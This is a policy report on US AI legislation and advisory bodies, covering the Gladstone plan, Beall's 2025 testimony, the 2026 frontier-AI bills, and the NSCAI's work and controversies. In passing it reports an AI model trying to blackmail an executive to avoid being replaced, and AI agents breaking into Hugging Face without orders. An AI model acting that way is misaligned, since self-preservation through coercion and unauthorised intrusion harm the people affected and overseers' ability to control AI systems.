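The letter went to Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. In May 2024 they published their own plan, the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024), which grew out of nine forums held in the fall of 2023 with more than 150 experts. Andrew Ng, Yoshua Bengio, Greg Allen and the head of MIRI attended, but the working group did not list any of Gladstone's three authors among the participants.

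The policy chapters don't mention Gladstone either, and its plan, then two months old, had no traceable influence on the roadmap. The roadmap did draw on the NSCAI's three-year-old report. The four senators credited the commission by name when they adopted its spending target of at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defense. They also recommended that committees consider its advice on AI and biological weapons.

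Some of the roadmap's requests resemble Gladstone's. The working group asked committees to study security mechanisms built into advanced chips, the difference between open and closed models, and when the government should require tests before release. It also raised the possibility of classifying an AI system that would be too dangerous in an adversary's hands, much as the Energy Department restricts information about nuclear weapons. But nearly all of these were requests to explore a subject, and they do not show that the senators supported the proposals.

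The working group also preferred to regulate models by what they can do. It had heard proposals to regulate them by the amount of computation, as Gladstone's example tiers did, but suggested using such proxies only where tests could not measure a model's abilities directly. Regulating by ability avoids banning a large but harmless model, but it requires reliable tests, which may not exist when a new model is ready.

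The roadmap asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was and how much harm it could do, and then write a policy. Gladstone had proposed interim safeguards that would not depend on such a study. The Senate's approach was reasonable given how little evidence it had, but the roadmap set no deadline for any of these steps.

In December 2024, a House task force led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published a 253-page report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to Iyer and Hendrix's *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024). Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024) summarized the report's message as promoting AI by empowering federal agencies to adopt it, with guardrails to protect Americans and national security. That approach differs considerably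 from a plan to stop the largest training runs. With 89 recommendations, the report was almost certain to cover some of the same subjects as Gladstone's, so overlap alone would be weak evidence of influence. The task force's clearer legacy is that both chairmen introduced bills on frontier AI in 2026.

### From limiting AI to securing it

The Harris brothers spent the next year studying how the government could back a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks, without losing it to Chinese spies or saboteurs. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and constitutional lawyers. They found serious weaknesses in the security of labs and data centers and in supply chains that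 depend on Chinese manufacturers. They blacked out many of the details, which was responsible but leaves readers unable to check some of the most alarming claims.

One of those claims was that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. The brothers also wrote that insiders had told them, during their earlier investigation, that foreign governments were regularly stealing leading models' weights. That is a stronger claim than they had made in the 2024 plan, though they credited most labs with improving their security somewhat since then.

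Their policy advice had changed more than their view of the danger. In 2024 they described how an agency might forbid training AI models above a certain size. A year later they wrote that a national project would need a new data center designed for security from the start, counterintelligence operations to disrupt rival projects, and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no one person or small group could control the system. They still warned that people might be unable to control superintelligence, but they wanted to balance research on control against "an imperative for speed".

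This seems to conflict with their earlier argument that competition makes developers neglect safety, because a government racing China would be under the same pressure. The brothers made a good case for security. If China can steal whatever American labs invent, the United States has no real lead to protect, so securing the labs makes sense whether or not the country builds superintelligence. But that doesn't justify hurrying to build a system the country may not be able to control.

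Harris and Harris spoke to dozens of congressional offices, but they described this as a way to learn which ideas legislators would accept and how far opinion would have to move. Congress may therefore have influenced them more than they influenced Congress. They also cited the USCC's call, five months earlier, for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and the growing view among many of their contacts at the labs that AI is a national security technology.

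The change was only a partial reversal, since both reports assume that private companies can't be left to manage the most powerful systems alone. During the research for the 2024 plan, a lab researcher privately urged Jeremie Harris to recommend that the government nationalize frontier AI, but the brothers considered this extreme at the time.

### Beall's two races

Mark Beall gave Congress different advice on June 25, 2025, at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that the chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced him as a co-founder of Gladstone. Neither Moolenaar's introduction nor Beall's opening statement mentioned the plan that Beall had helped write.

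Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial, military and political advantage, and he wanted the United States to win it through "deregulation and acceleration", wider military use of AI and better enforcement of chip controls. The other was a race toward superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time. In his written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, he said this race "cannot be won – only survived" and might require a treaty. In person, he more cautiously proposed a narrow dialogue with China if very powerful and uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

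Beall asked for a classified program to measure the risks of weaponization and loss of control, the two dangers the Gladstone team had been hired to assess. He no longer asked for a licensing agency or a cap on training. A testing program is much easier for a legislator to support than a ban, and it could supply some of the evidence that the 2024 plan lacked. But it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model unless Congress also decided what should happen after a bad result.

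By mid-2025, the Harris brothers and Beall, who had written the plan together, disagreed about superintelligence. The Harrises thought it could give the United States a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage, in which case holding back could give China that advantage instead. Beall thought nobody could win the race to build it, and if he is right, a national project would bring the disaster closer. The disagreement depends largely on whether the builders of such a system could control it, which none of the three claimed to know.

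Beall's distinction did not persuade everyone. Representative Torres of New York said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for others. Representative Moulton of Massachusetts asked what should go into an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions, but time ran out before Beall could explain what he wanted on superintelligence. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to share human values and obey the law. Mowshowitz objected in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that nobody knows how to ensure either.

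Mowshowitz thought most of the hearing was rhetoric about beating China, but saw an unusual amount of real interest in AGI. Peter Wildeford called it the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. Wildeford is Beall's colleague at the AI Policy Network, so he was not a neutral judge.

### Where the bills stand

Many more bills on frontier AI were before Congress by the summer of 2026. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, describes several that overlap with Gladstone's proposals. None of the bills in this table had passed either chamber by August 3.

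| Bill | Main provision | Closest idea in the Gladstone plan |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers register and undergo yearly audits, and the government can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Emergency powers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies must be able to shut their systems down, and the government can order them to act after an incident | Emergency powers |
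| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers report certain dangerous activity within seven days | Interim safeguards |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | The National Security Agency writes a guide to protecting AI from theft | Protection of model weights |
| Chip Security Act | The Commerce Department sets standards for security mechanisms in chips | Supply-chain controls |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers and deployers can be held liable in court for harm their systems cause | Liability |

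Obernolte's FRONTIER Act comes closest to the 2024 plan. The Commerce Department could suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company for 45 days after a preliminary finding, and for 90 days after a final one. Violating such an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime. But developers could train a model without permission and proceed until the government found a danger. The bill would license independent organizations that check the largest developers' safety work, not the models. It would also stop states from adding their own rules on disclosing catastrophic risks. Beall had told the House committee that combining federal safeguards with limits on state laws would be ideal, but President Trump's advisers were also working on overriding state laws, so this resemblance also does not prove influence.

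Two members of the committee that heard Beall have sponsored bills in the table. Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the incident-reporting bill and joined Lieu on the kill-switch bill. He may have remembered Beall's warnings, but he had also heard Jack Clark of Anthropic describe experiments in which a model tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Darin LaHood of Illinois sponsored the bill on AI theft, which Beall's testimony almost certainly didn't prompt. The House numbers bills in order of introduction, and LaHood's has a lower number than one Krishnamoorthi said he was introducing on the day of the hearing.

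Durbin and Hawley, who were so pessimistic in 2024, sponsored the liability bill. Liability requires less technical knowledge from Congress than licensing does, because courts would examine each case after the harm occurred. But liability is a poor remedy for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue, or one so costly that the company can't pay.

The administration's improvised controls on model releases gave senators another reason to legislate. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent that August, a group of senators told the administration that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework". They wanted public rules that companies could understand and that still let the government act quickly against a real danger. Their argument is close to the case for a licensing agency, although a law on evaluation would not have to require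 licenses.

A few bills would restrict AI development itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt building and upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products, share the economic gains with workers and protect communities from higher energy costs. The halt would limit computing power, as Gladstone wanted, but the reasons for it have much more to do with jobs, electricity and the environment.

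Sanders went further in September 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill had not become law by early December. It is stricter than the Gladstone plan, which would have let an agency raise the limit over time. Reason said in its headline that the ban would criminalize AI that people already use, and critics had made a similar complaint about Gladstone's example tiers.

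All of these bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. In November Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Its drafters would have to decide how much AI can contribute to building AI before the ban applies. Insiders at one lab had told Harris and Harris that AI was already writing as much as half of the lab's code in February 2025.

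## The National Security Commission on AI: how it worked and what risks it saw

JASON is a historically secretive group of scientists who advise the U.S. government. Its 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, gave the Pentagon much calmer advice about AGI than Gladstone's plan did seven years later. Congress created the NSCAI in 2018, and its commissioners were no more worried about AGI than JASON had been, though they worried a great deal about China.

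### JASON's advice to the Pentagon

The Pentagon research office that sponsored the study hoped to build AGI. It wrote in the assignment that intelligent machines worked reasonably well in narrow, predictable settings but adapted poorly to the uncertain ones that matter to the military. It asked JASON four questions:

- Had researchers made the breakthroughs a machine would need to acquire knowledge of all kinds? JASON answered "Generally speaking, no", because AI was still advancing one domain at a time.
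- Had they made enough progress on general reasoning and planning? JASON credited deep learning with progress on some open-ended problems, such as driving in cities, but did not consider this an element of general intelligence.
- Did anyone understand human social thinking well enough to design systems that people would trust? JASON answered no, but saw considerable potential in systems that represent their users' goals.
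- Could developers check that AI agents would do what people wanted? JASON called the methods for this "immature".

The last question came from a 2015 open letter about the pitfalls of AI, whose signers included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. JASON wrote that talk of "existential threats" from AI seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, but cited no survey of them. It quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers who saw no "imminent threat to humankind", because no machine had lasting goals of its own and none was likely to have them soon. That view was defensible in 2016, but it didn't rule out a more distant danger. Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, went further than the scientists had.

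JASON advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research "modest" and to significantly support AI that helps people do their jobs. It also wanted AI to become an engineering discipline, because neural networks were weak on reliability, accountability and resistance to attack. The engineering advice has held up better than the AGI advice. JASON expected deep learning to have only a modest effect on AGI, but deep learning produced the general-purpose models that the frontier labs now hope to develop into AGI.

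JASON was more farsighted in one passage about a picture of a street musician. It noted that no machine could then discuss whether another person in the picture was about to leave a tip, but thought it "by no means impossible" that training on enough data about human behavior would change this. Today's chatbots can easily discuss such a picture.

### The commission's members and procedure

Section 1051 of the defense law for fiscal year 2019 required the commission to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defense, according to the NSCAI's *Preface*. The topics in the law included competitiveness, military risks, investment in research, the workforce, ethics, data standards and the future evolution of AI.

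Members of Congress appointed most of the 15 commissioners, according to The Hill's *US ‘unprepared’ to defend against new AI threats, report finds*. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft were also members, which led to complaints about conflicts of interest.

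The commissioners began work in the spring of 2019. They thought AI was moving too fast for them to save all their advice for the end, so they also sent Congress and the executive branch interim reports and memos. Federal agencies lent the commission civilian and military staff, and legislators and their aides worked closely with it, according to the NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*. This help made the commission's proposals more practical, but it also made the commission depend on some of the agencies whose work it was judging.

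The commission held five public plenary sessions, streamed online, that lasted about 15 hours in total. That is less than an hour for each of the final report's 16 chapters, so the commissioners must have done most of their bargaining elsewhere. But they released more than 2,500 pages of material and responded to more than two dozen freedom-of-information requests. The NSCAI's *Interim Report* has an appendix naming the organizations they consulted, which lets readers check whether the commissioners left out an important group, though not what each group advised.

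At a public meeting in March 2021, the commissioners voted to approve the final report, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* says Schmidt called its recommendations "a distillation of hundreds and hundreds of experts". Almost every chapter came with a "blueprint" of steps for particular agencies, and the appendices contained draft laws and a table of proposed spending.

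### The danger of falling behind

Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commissioners thought China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within ten years if trends did not change. They already considered China an equal in many areas and ahead in some applications.

The NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) explains why the commissioners thought a lost lead would be hard to recover. A company with more users collects more data, and that data improves its algorithms, which attract more users. Eventually a few companies dominate the market. If those companies were Chinese, Beijing could collect data on people around the world and pressure their governments.

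Chips were the most obvious weak point. Schmidt and Work wrote that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They thought the government might need to spend $35 billion to revive domestic chipmaking. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China.

Because the commissioners saw delay as dangerous, they reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the Gladstone team's three years later. Harris and colleagues saw the race to build better AI as a cause of accidents and theft. Schmidt and Work wrote that the country "should embrace the AI competition", partly because competition speeds up innovation. Both groups may have been right, since a country can be in danger from a rival's AI and from its own, but the commission paid far more attention to the danger from a rival's.

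### The five threats

The NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* lists five threats that adversaries were already using against the United States or soon would be:

- Disinformation. A propagandist could send a million people a million different messages, each based on the target's beliefs and emotional state.
- Data harvesting. A foreign government could combine stolen records with data on sale commercially to track, manipulate or blackmail individuals.
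- Cyberattacks. AI could automate attacks and help malware to change its form and hide. Malware that changes its form already made up more than 90% of malicious program files.
- Attacks on AI systems. An attacker could corrupt a model's training data or trick it into making mistakes. Only three of 28 organizations in one survey had the right tools to protect their systems.
- Biotechnology. AI might help someone engineer a pathogen to be especially lethal or to target people with a particular genetic profile.

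The commissioners proposed a 24-hour center to counter foreign disinformation, teams of experts to find weaknesses in the government's AI systems by attacking them, and a broader national strategy on biological threats. These proposals were useful, but they all assumed an adversary. A footnote defines a threat as "an adversary capability paired with a vulnerability". A model that escaped its developers' control would not fit this definition, because no adversary would be using it.

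The commissioners worried about AI that failed by itself, mostly because they thought commanders would not adopt unpredictable systems and Congress would not fund them. The NSCAI recommended better testing and more research into reliability.

The commissioners considered failures most dangerous in a confrontation between two armed states. A drone might misread a maneuver and fire, and the other side's systems might fire back before any officer understood what had happened. They thought AI would speed up warfare and leave less time to calm a crisis. They wanted the United States to discuss the problem in its existing security talks with Russia and to start similar talks with China. The talks could lead to an agreement on how autonomous military systems should behave, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They could also lead to "automated escalation tripwires" being built into the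 systems, which would prevent them from escalating a conflict in certain situations without human intervention.

### Autonomous weapons

In their November 2019 interim report, the commissioners called adopting AI for defense "an urgent national imperative" but denied "glorifying the prospect of AI-enabled warfare", according to Breaking Defense (2019). The final report sets out their position in a separate chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*.

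The commission concluded that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war if people designed and tested them properly and a human authorized their use. Once a commander had approved an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could carry out the remaining steps by itself. A weapon in a crowded city would need to check with a human more often than one deep underwater, where there is less to hit by mistake.

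The commissioners also thought such weapons could save lives. They cited a study of the war in Afghanistan which found that misidentifying targets caused about half of the incidents in which U.S. forces harmed civilians. That finding shows room for improvement, but not that a machine would identify targets better than soldiers in the same conditions.

Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* argued that the commission should have examined the danger to civilians more closely. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target, so they may not know what it will strike. This weakens the commission's claim that a human would always remain accountable. A commander can take responsibility for the result, but this doesn't help the victims of a strike nobody foresaw.

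The commissioners had three reasons for rejecting a global ban:

- Countries had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition.
- Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need to see the code inside other countries' weapons at short notice.
- Russia and China would probably sign and then ignore the treaty, so it would mainly restrict the United States and its allies.

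Verification is the most serious of these problems. A tank factory is hard to hide, but an army could make a remote-controlled drone autonomous with a software update after the inspectors left. The commissioners asked the Defense and Energy departments to look for technical solutions, such as tamper-proof records that inspectors could spot-check, and left open the possibility of banning particular types of weapon once verification was possible. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted the commissioners' confidence in well-tested weapons with the view of many human rights and arms control advocates, who do not trust fully autonomous weapons to comply with the laws of war.

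In the meantime, the commissioners relied on the Pentagon's procedures. Under a 2012 directive, senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it. The commissioners judged that these rules could ensure American weapons would be safe and lawful. But the directive is department policy, so later officials can rewrite it without asking Congress.

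### Nuclear decisions

The commissioners were stricter about nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans may decide to use them, and to press Russia and China to make the same promise. Russia had reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launches, and in unofficial talks Chinese representatives had hesitated to commit themselves.

Nobody could verify such a promise either, but the commissioners thought it would still help. They called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but in that game each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so an unverifiable promise would be worthless. Their argument fits a different game, in which each country prefers to keep humans in charge as long as it believes its rivals are doing so too, and reassurance can therefore work. The commissioners conceded in a footnote that it would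 not work on a leader who automated launches because he distrusted his own officers.

Another footnote allows AI to help with early warning, for example by combining data from several sensors to rule out false alarms, which could make a mistaken launch less likely. But a president who has only minutes to decide, and whose only information comes from an AI system, has less control than the promise suggests.

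The United States committed to human control of nuclear weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What the commission wrote about AGI

The executive summary does not mention AGI. In the January 2021 draft, the commissioners described it as the goal of extending AI "beyond narrow, vertical wedges of expertise", without specifying how far beyond. They expected more general AI to have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security. But they wrote that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", and that the country "should not shy away from" studying such systems and trying to build them. The USCC recommended a stronger version of this in 2024. The final report's overview of the technology, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, has a passage with the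 same heading and first sentence, which contrasts the narrow skills of existing AI with human abilities.

The draft gives no source for the words "decades away". The only footnote in the passage cites two online articles listing companies that were trying to build AGI. The commissioners also admitted that forecasting AI was difficult, writing that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems that could write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose". The footnote to that remark cites the paper on GPT-3, the model that had confirmed the Harris brothers' fears. The commissioners treated it as a surprise but did not shorten their estimate of decades.

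In October 2020 the Future of Life Institute (2020) and two other groups concerned with AI risk urged the commission to take "an expansive view" of risk and go "well beyond traditional strategic concerns". The executive summary of the commission's report, published five months later, covers disinformation, cyberattacks, biosecurity and accidental escalation, but not AI that people can no longer control. The chapter on weapons does use the words "loss of control", but in a proposal for features that would stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon.

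But at least one commissioner, Jason Matheny, had thought about such dangers. He had published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction.

### Strengths and limits of consensus

A commission that needs agreement among technology executives, scientists and former officials will drop proposals that any large group of them considers unworkable, so the proposals that remain are likely to be practical. The NSCAI also had two years, borrowed staff and access to agencies, which let it write detailed instructions and draft laws. Three people wrote the Gladstone plan, and they could not have matched this.

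Consensus is much less useful for measuring a danger. In the footnote that defines a threat, the commissioners wrote that threats can be graded by seriousness, likelihood and imminence, but they did not give likelihoods for the five they listed. Malware that was already common is on the same list as a pathogen that someone might one day design to target people with a particular genetic profile. A legislator with a fixed budget for both would not know how to divide it.

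Agreed wording can also hide large differences of opinion. Suppose one commissioner thought there was a 5% chance of AGI by 2050, and another thought there was a 90% chance but did not expect it before the 2040s. Both could have signed a statement that it was "decades away and in no way guaranteed", although they would probably want very different budgets for safety research. The commission could have asked all 15 members for private estimates and published them without names. The estimates might not have been accurate, but they would have shown Congress how much the members disagreed.

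Schmidt and Work wrote that the members had "achieved consensus on critical points", which suggests they disagreed about others. The chapter on autonomous weapons gives only the commission's collective judgments. If some members had doubts about rejecting a ban, legislators could not learn from the chapter how many did or why.

The commission's assignment also shaped how it treated military risks. The part of the law about those risks, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*, names the law of armed conflict, humanitarian law and "escalation dynamics". The commission's chapter on autonomous weapons covers the legal questions and then escalation. JASON had discussed whether people could trust AGI because its sponsor asked, but Congress did not ask the NSCAI that question directly.

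But the assignment only partly excuses the commission. The law required it to consider the future evolution of AI, and defined AI to include systems "designed to think or act like a human". The commissioners therefore had enough room to examine what might go wrong with AGI, but they had decided AGI was too far off to need much attention.

### The commission's expectations in 2026

The best-known date in the report was 2025, its target for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready". For the Pentagon, the NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defined this as basic digital skills for troops and access to the infrastructure and software needed for "ubiquitous AI integration" in training, exercises and operations. The Pentagon met part of this definition in December 2025, when it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave its staff access to commercial AI models. This is much less than using AI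 in every operation, but "ubiquitous" is too vague to measure how far the department fell short.

The forecast about China runs until 2031. China had not overtaken the United States by 2026, when Demis Hassabis put it about six months behind. This doesn't prove the commissioners wrong, because they forecast only what would happen if trends continued, and the United States has since restricted China's access to advanced chips. Their concern also still looks reasonable because a six-month gap is small.

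The warning about disinformation was right about the technology, since language models can now write a different message for every recipient at very little cost. It is harder to establish how many people such messages have persuaded.

The estimate that AGI was "decades away" now looks wrong, although fewer than six years have passed and people still disagree about what would count as AGI. AI models can now do a skilled programmer's work for a day or more and prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. CNAS (2026) notes forecasts that AGI could emerge in the near to medium term, and bases a study of competition between the United States and China on the assumption that it is imminent or already here.

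The forecast about cyberattacks has held up best. The commissioners drew on a 2019 workshop at the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says that recent advances, including AI agents, have given these long-expected problems "new visibility and urgency". But the commissioners expected the attacks to come from foreign governments, criminals and terrorists, not from AI agents acting without orders, like those that broke into Hugging Face.

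## What Congress enacted from the commission, and the objections to it

Congress enacted some of the NSCAI's proposals two months before the commissioners voted on their final report. The commissioners had sent their first quarterly recommendations in March 2020, early enough for the House to use them in that year's defense bill. *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included a funding table and an appendix of draft legislation that congressional staff could start from.

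### Allies in Congress

The chairs and senior minority members of six House and Senate committees appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the secretaries of defense and commerce appointed the other three. In March 2018, Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced the bill to create the commission, and she spoke at its first plenary session a year later. By 2020 she was the senior Republican on the Armed Services subcommittee that dealt with AI. She and the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, James Langevin of Rhode Island, sponsored 11 amendments based on the commission's March 2020 recommendations, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), the transcript of a September 2020 hearing.

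The commission's recommendations also benefited from being included in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year, while most bills fail. Congress enacted the fiscal 2021 act on January 1, 2021, over President Trump's veto.

Four commissioners testified again on March 12, 2021, soon after the final report came out. Representative Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts joked that legislators normally assume a 750-page document is that long to keep people from reading it, but he said this one was an exception and praised its appendix of draft laws, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Mike Rogers of Alabama, the full committee's senior Republican, promised that the report would not "sit on a shelf".

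The commission then had time to lobby for its recommendations. Its executive director, Yll Bajraktari, said the commissioners would spend the next six months working with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon, and would try to get specific proposals into the next NDAA, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. The Gladstone team, by contrast, had worked for the State Department, and no congressional committee was expecting its plan.

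### How many recommendations became law

Langevin counted 13 provisions in the fiscal 2021 act that came from the March 2020 recommendations, most of them about the AI workforce. The trade site All About Circuits counted 17 recommendations in the act. Tara Rigler, a former commission spokesperson, put the number at 19 in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), and the commission claimed "over 19" in its closing statement, according to ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*.

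These counts don't necessarily conflict. Langevin counted provisions that came from one set of recommendations, and the commission had issued more recommendations before the act passed. One provision can also carry out two recommendations, or only part of one. Nineteen is a reasonable figure to use, but it comes from the commission, which had an interest in reporting a high number.

The Batch also reported that Congress had put the commission's recommendations into more than 190 laws in 2021. That can't be right, because the defense act that President Biden signed on December 27 was only the 81st law of a Congress that began in January. The figure may be a typo for "over 19".

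Even an accurate count of the recommendations Congress enacted shows little about the commission's importance, since it gives a test of recruits' computational thinking the same weight as money for research. The count also overstates the commission's role. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) points out that many of the act's AI provisions built on bills that members had already introduced.

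The final report contained more than 100 recommendations for Congress, over 50 of them for the Armed Services committees. How many became law is harder to count. The commission dissolved on October 1, 2021, before the fiscal 2022 act passed, so it published no count for that act. Section 247 of the act requires the defense secretary to report to Congress every year on the commission's recommendations, according to SparkGov's *4 Key Takeaways from the Passage of the National Defense Authorization Act*. It does not oblige the Pentagon to adopt them. The fiscal 2023 act also has many AI provisions, which Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2023* (2022) describes, but they did not necessarily come from the commission.

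The commission also took credit for executive action. Rigler told The Batch that the State Department had formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. But the department had told Congress about its plan for such a bureau in June 2019, a month before the commission's first report. The commission therefore didn't originate the plan, though it may have helped advance it.

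### Research computing

The commissioners wanted a national research infrastructure with cloud computing, test facilities and large, open training datasets. Schmidt told the House in 2021 that it would let others besides "the top five companies" innovate, especially start-ups and universities.

The fiscal 2021 act had already created a task force to plan such a resource. Senators had proposed the task force in a separate bill in June 2020, so the commission shares the credit. The task force finished its plan in January 2023, and the National Science Foundation opened a small-scale pilot a year later under President Biden's executive order on AI. A bill to make the resource permanent failed to pass before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

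### The $40 billion request

Schmidt asked Congress for up to $40 billion a year for AI research and development. For the non-defense part, *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) proposed doubling spending every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Work told the committee that the Pentagon should spend another $8 billion a year by 2025.

Doubling spending each year to reach $32 billion by 2026 means spending $2 billion in 2022, $4 billion in 2023, $8 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in 2025. The last increase would be $16 billion, far more than the National Science Foundation's 2024 budget of about $9 billion. Congress could make the early increases fairly easily, but the later ones would compete with all other federal spending.

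The fiscal 2021 act authorized several billion dollars for AI research. But an authorization only sets how much Congress may spend, and the money comes from a separate appropriations law. In May 2024 the Senate's AI working group still described the $32 billion as a goal.

Congress was more generous with chips. The commission had suggested that reviving domestic chipmaking might take $35 billion, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives. The commission wasn't solely responsible for this funding either, since members of Congress had introduced an earlier version of the bill in June 2020 and a worldwide chip shortage had made the subject urgent.

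### Testing military AI

The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to improve its testing as AI systems became more numerous and complex. They also wanted senior officials across the government to be responsible for the safe use of AI. Work asked the Pentagon to set goals for AI readiness by the end of fiscal 2021.

Congress responded mostly by ordering assessments. The fiscal 2021 act required the Pentagon to assess whether it could ensure that the AI it bought was ethically and responsibly developed. The fiscal 2022 act required it to set performance objectives for adopting AI, which was close to Work's request. Such objectives can measure whether the armed forces are using more AI, but not whether the AI works. In May 2025 the defense secretary cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing of weapons by about half, although the commission had wanted more testing as well as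 more AI in the armed forces.

### The academy that Congress did not create

The commission's most popular idea at the March 2021 hearing was a Digital Service Academy, a university that would train civilians in AI and other technical subjects. Students would pay no tuition but would have to work for the government for five years. Lynch was already co-sponsoring a bill to create it, and Stefanik and Rogers supported the idea. Schmidt said several universities had offered to help, and Work put the initial cost at $40 million.

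Congress has not created the academy. Commissioner Mignon Clyburn admitted at the hearing that people had asked whether the country needed another institution and how much it would cost. She also said the first class might not graduate for seven years. Stefanik pointed out that that would be well after 2025, when the commission wanted the Pentagon to be ready for AI.

Clyburn also recommended expanding existing scholarship programs, which could produce graduates sooner. Members could therefore support the goal without paying for a new campus. Peter Welch of Vermont told the commissioners he was frustrated that practical obstacles, some of them in Congress, kept members from acting even though both parties agreed on the urgency.

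### Closed meetings

In February 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research group, began asking for the commission's records and access to its meetings, and it sued that September. According to EPIC, the commission opened none of its plenary or working group meetings to the public in its first year.

The government argued that the commission was exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request an agency's existing records. Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (McFadden, 2019). The government had invited him not to read the law literally, which he compared to "a stranger offering candy to a child" (quoted in EPIC's *VICTORY*, 2019).

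In June 2020 McFadden ruled that the commission also had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their records. The opinion, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), contrasts the act's focus on future meetings with the other law's focus on existing records. The commission announced its first public plenary session about a month later, according to EPIC (2020), and held it on July 20. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reports that the parties settled the case in July 2021.

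The NSCAI answered the charge of secrecy in its final report by naming transparency as one of its two guiding principles and citing its five public sessions and its release of documents. It made an exception for classified material, which is reasonable for a commission on national security. But all five sessions took place after it lost in court. The March 2020 recommendations, the source of Langevin's 13 provisions, came four months before the first public session, so the public could not watch the commissioners debate the proposals that had the clearest effect on the law.

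### Commissioners with something to gain

Schmidt filed a 38-page financial disclosure when he joined the commission, far longer than the other commissioners'. The government withheld all of it when EPIC asked for records, according to EPIC's *Playing Both Sides*.

A CNBC investigation, reposted by Newsio, found that Schmidt made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission. The first was in Beacon, which uses AI in its products for freight shippers. CNBC quoted the view that this was "absolutely a conflict of interest" but found no indication that he had broken any law or ethics rule. It also noted that Congress had designed the commission as an outside advisory group of people from industry.

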